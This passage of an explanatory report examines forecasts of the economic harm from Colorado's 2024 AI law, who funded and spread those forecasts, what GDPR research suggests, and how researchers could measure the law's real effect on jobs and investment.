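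A 1% increase would cost a hospital that spends $500 million a year another $5 million, enough to pay dozens of people to work full-time on impact assessments. A hospital with many AI systems might need some of those people, but the assumption applies the same increase to every school and estate agent in the six industries, including those that use no AI in important decisions. Young and colleagues estimated that complying with the law in hiring and other personnel decisions across the state would cost at most $99.4 million and reduce employment by at most 1,480 jobs in 2030.

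Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated the 40,000 figure as what the institute "projects the law will cost Colorado". They also wrote that the institute projected a 1% fall in the state's productivity. But Young and colleagues had taken the 1% from a Florida think tank's assumption and asked what would happen if such a fall occurred in Colorado. Crenshaw and Richards applied the 1% to the whole country and warned that the United States could lose up to 713,000 jobs.

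The institute calls itself non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a summary of tax filings, lists $4.7 million in grants to the institute between 2020 and 2025. The largest donor was the Adolph Coors Foundation, which gave $1.4 million. The Christian P. Anschutz Foundation gave $200,000.

Colorado Times Recorder (2026), a progressive outlet critical of the institute, reports that the billionaire Phil Anschutz owns The Denver Gazette, the Colorado Springs Gazette and Colorado Politics. Those three outlets accounted for 40% of the institute's press mentions between January 2020 and February 2026, which helps explain how its numbers spread. None of the institute's main donors is an AI company, and there is no sign that an AI company paid for the forecast. However, the study's figures for the size of the technology sector and for venture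 funding come from the Colorado Technology Association, an industry group that lobbied on the law.

### What the European research suggests

The European study is still useful because it measured how investors responded to a new technology law. Its published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compares European start-ups with those in the United States and elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect, European companies received fewer investments and raised less money. The fall was especially large among companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

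Investment in European start-ups fell under the GDPR, which supports part of the business-climate argument. It fell even though the GDPR also covers companies outside Europe that serve people there, so a start-up could not escape the law just by moving. One possible reason is that young companies often find their first customers near home, while foreign competitors can wait before entering a market with difficult rules. A Denver start-up might have been in a similar position under Colorado's law.

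Investors in other places may also pull back. Jia, Jin and colleagues report in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer deals in the European Union after the GDPR took effect, particularly with newer and data-related companies. These investors shifted towards start-ups closer to home and more often invested alongside others, including European investors who led the deals.

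But the European Union passed the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it took effect, and the published study found "considerably lesser effects" during that interval. Colorado's 2024 law was repealed before it took effect. The research that Young and colleagues relied on therefore suggests that any loss of investment before the repeal was much smaller than the loss they predicted for when the law was in force.

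The comparison has limits. The GDPR covers most uses of personal data across a continent, while Colorado's law covered certain decisions in one state, which suggests a smaller effect in Colorado. But an investor can switch from Denver to Salt Lake City more easily than from Berlin to Boston, which could make the effect of a state law larger. The European studies also measured investment, not relocation, so they cannot show whether a state AI law makes companies move.

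### Colorado's economy while the law was pending

When the law passed, Colorado's technology sector employed about 10% of the state's workers and produced about 20% of its GDP, according to Young and colleagues. In 2024 Colorado ranked fifth among the states for venture funding and fourteenth for AI job postings, with 15,583. More than half of that year came after Polis signed the law. These rankings make a sudden collapse unlikely, but they don't show whether Colorado would have done better without the law.

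Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024 but lost 11,700 in 2025, its first annual loss since 2010 outside the pandemic. The tracker's entries for 2025 account for only 1,828 jobs, including 400 at True Anomaly's expansion in California, so the departures it found explain little of that loss. Gary Horvath, a Broomfield economist, told The Colorado Sun that state budget forecasts showed minimal growth in jobs and the economy through 2028. He thought the forecasts themselves might make a company's site selection team reconsider Colorado.

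New business registrations were 7.7% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but the total for the previous four quarters was down 5.9%, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Quarterly Business & Economic Indicators* (2025). These figures cover every kind of business and don't count AI companies separately.

Colorado's business rankings do not follow the law's history either. The state spent 15 years in the top ten of CNBC's list of the best states for business, then fell to 11th in 2023, a year before the law passed. It dropped to 16th in 2024 but returned to 11th in 2025, while the law was still on the books. In March 2026 the Common Sense Institute itself ranked Colorado seventh for overall economic performance, though more of its indicators had worsened than improved, according to The Gazette's *Exit of corporate HQs cited in Colorado Chamber Foundation report*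 (2026).

### How to measure the effect of a law that never started

To isolate the effect of the 2024 law, researchers would need to compare companies it was going to cover with similar companies it was not, both in Colorado and in another state.

Suppose investors funded 20 Colorado start-ups that sold hiring, lending or tenant-screening software in the two years before the law passed and 12 in the two years after, a 40% fall. If funding for other Colorado software start-ups fell by 25% over the same period, the state's general business climate might explain that much, leaving 15 percentage points. In Utah, funding for the same kinds of start-ups might also have fallen 10 points more than funding for other software companies, perhaps because investors everywhere had lost interest in those products. That would leave only 5 points to attribute to Colorado's AI law.

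The group started with 20 start-ups, so 5 points is one company and could easily be due to chance. Researchers could look for stronger evidence in the timing. If the law was deterring investment, funding for the covered companies should have dropped after May 2024 and perhaps recovered a little after the August 2025 delay or the May 2026 repeal. Researchers would need records of individual venture deals that show what each company sold, and payroll data that show when its jobs moved.

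Neither source would include a company that considered Colorado and chose another state. The best evidence about those companies would be the files of the state's economic development office and of the consultants who help businesses choose sites. The files would need to record why each company turned Colorado down, preferably in notes made at the time, before the AI law became a popular explanation.
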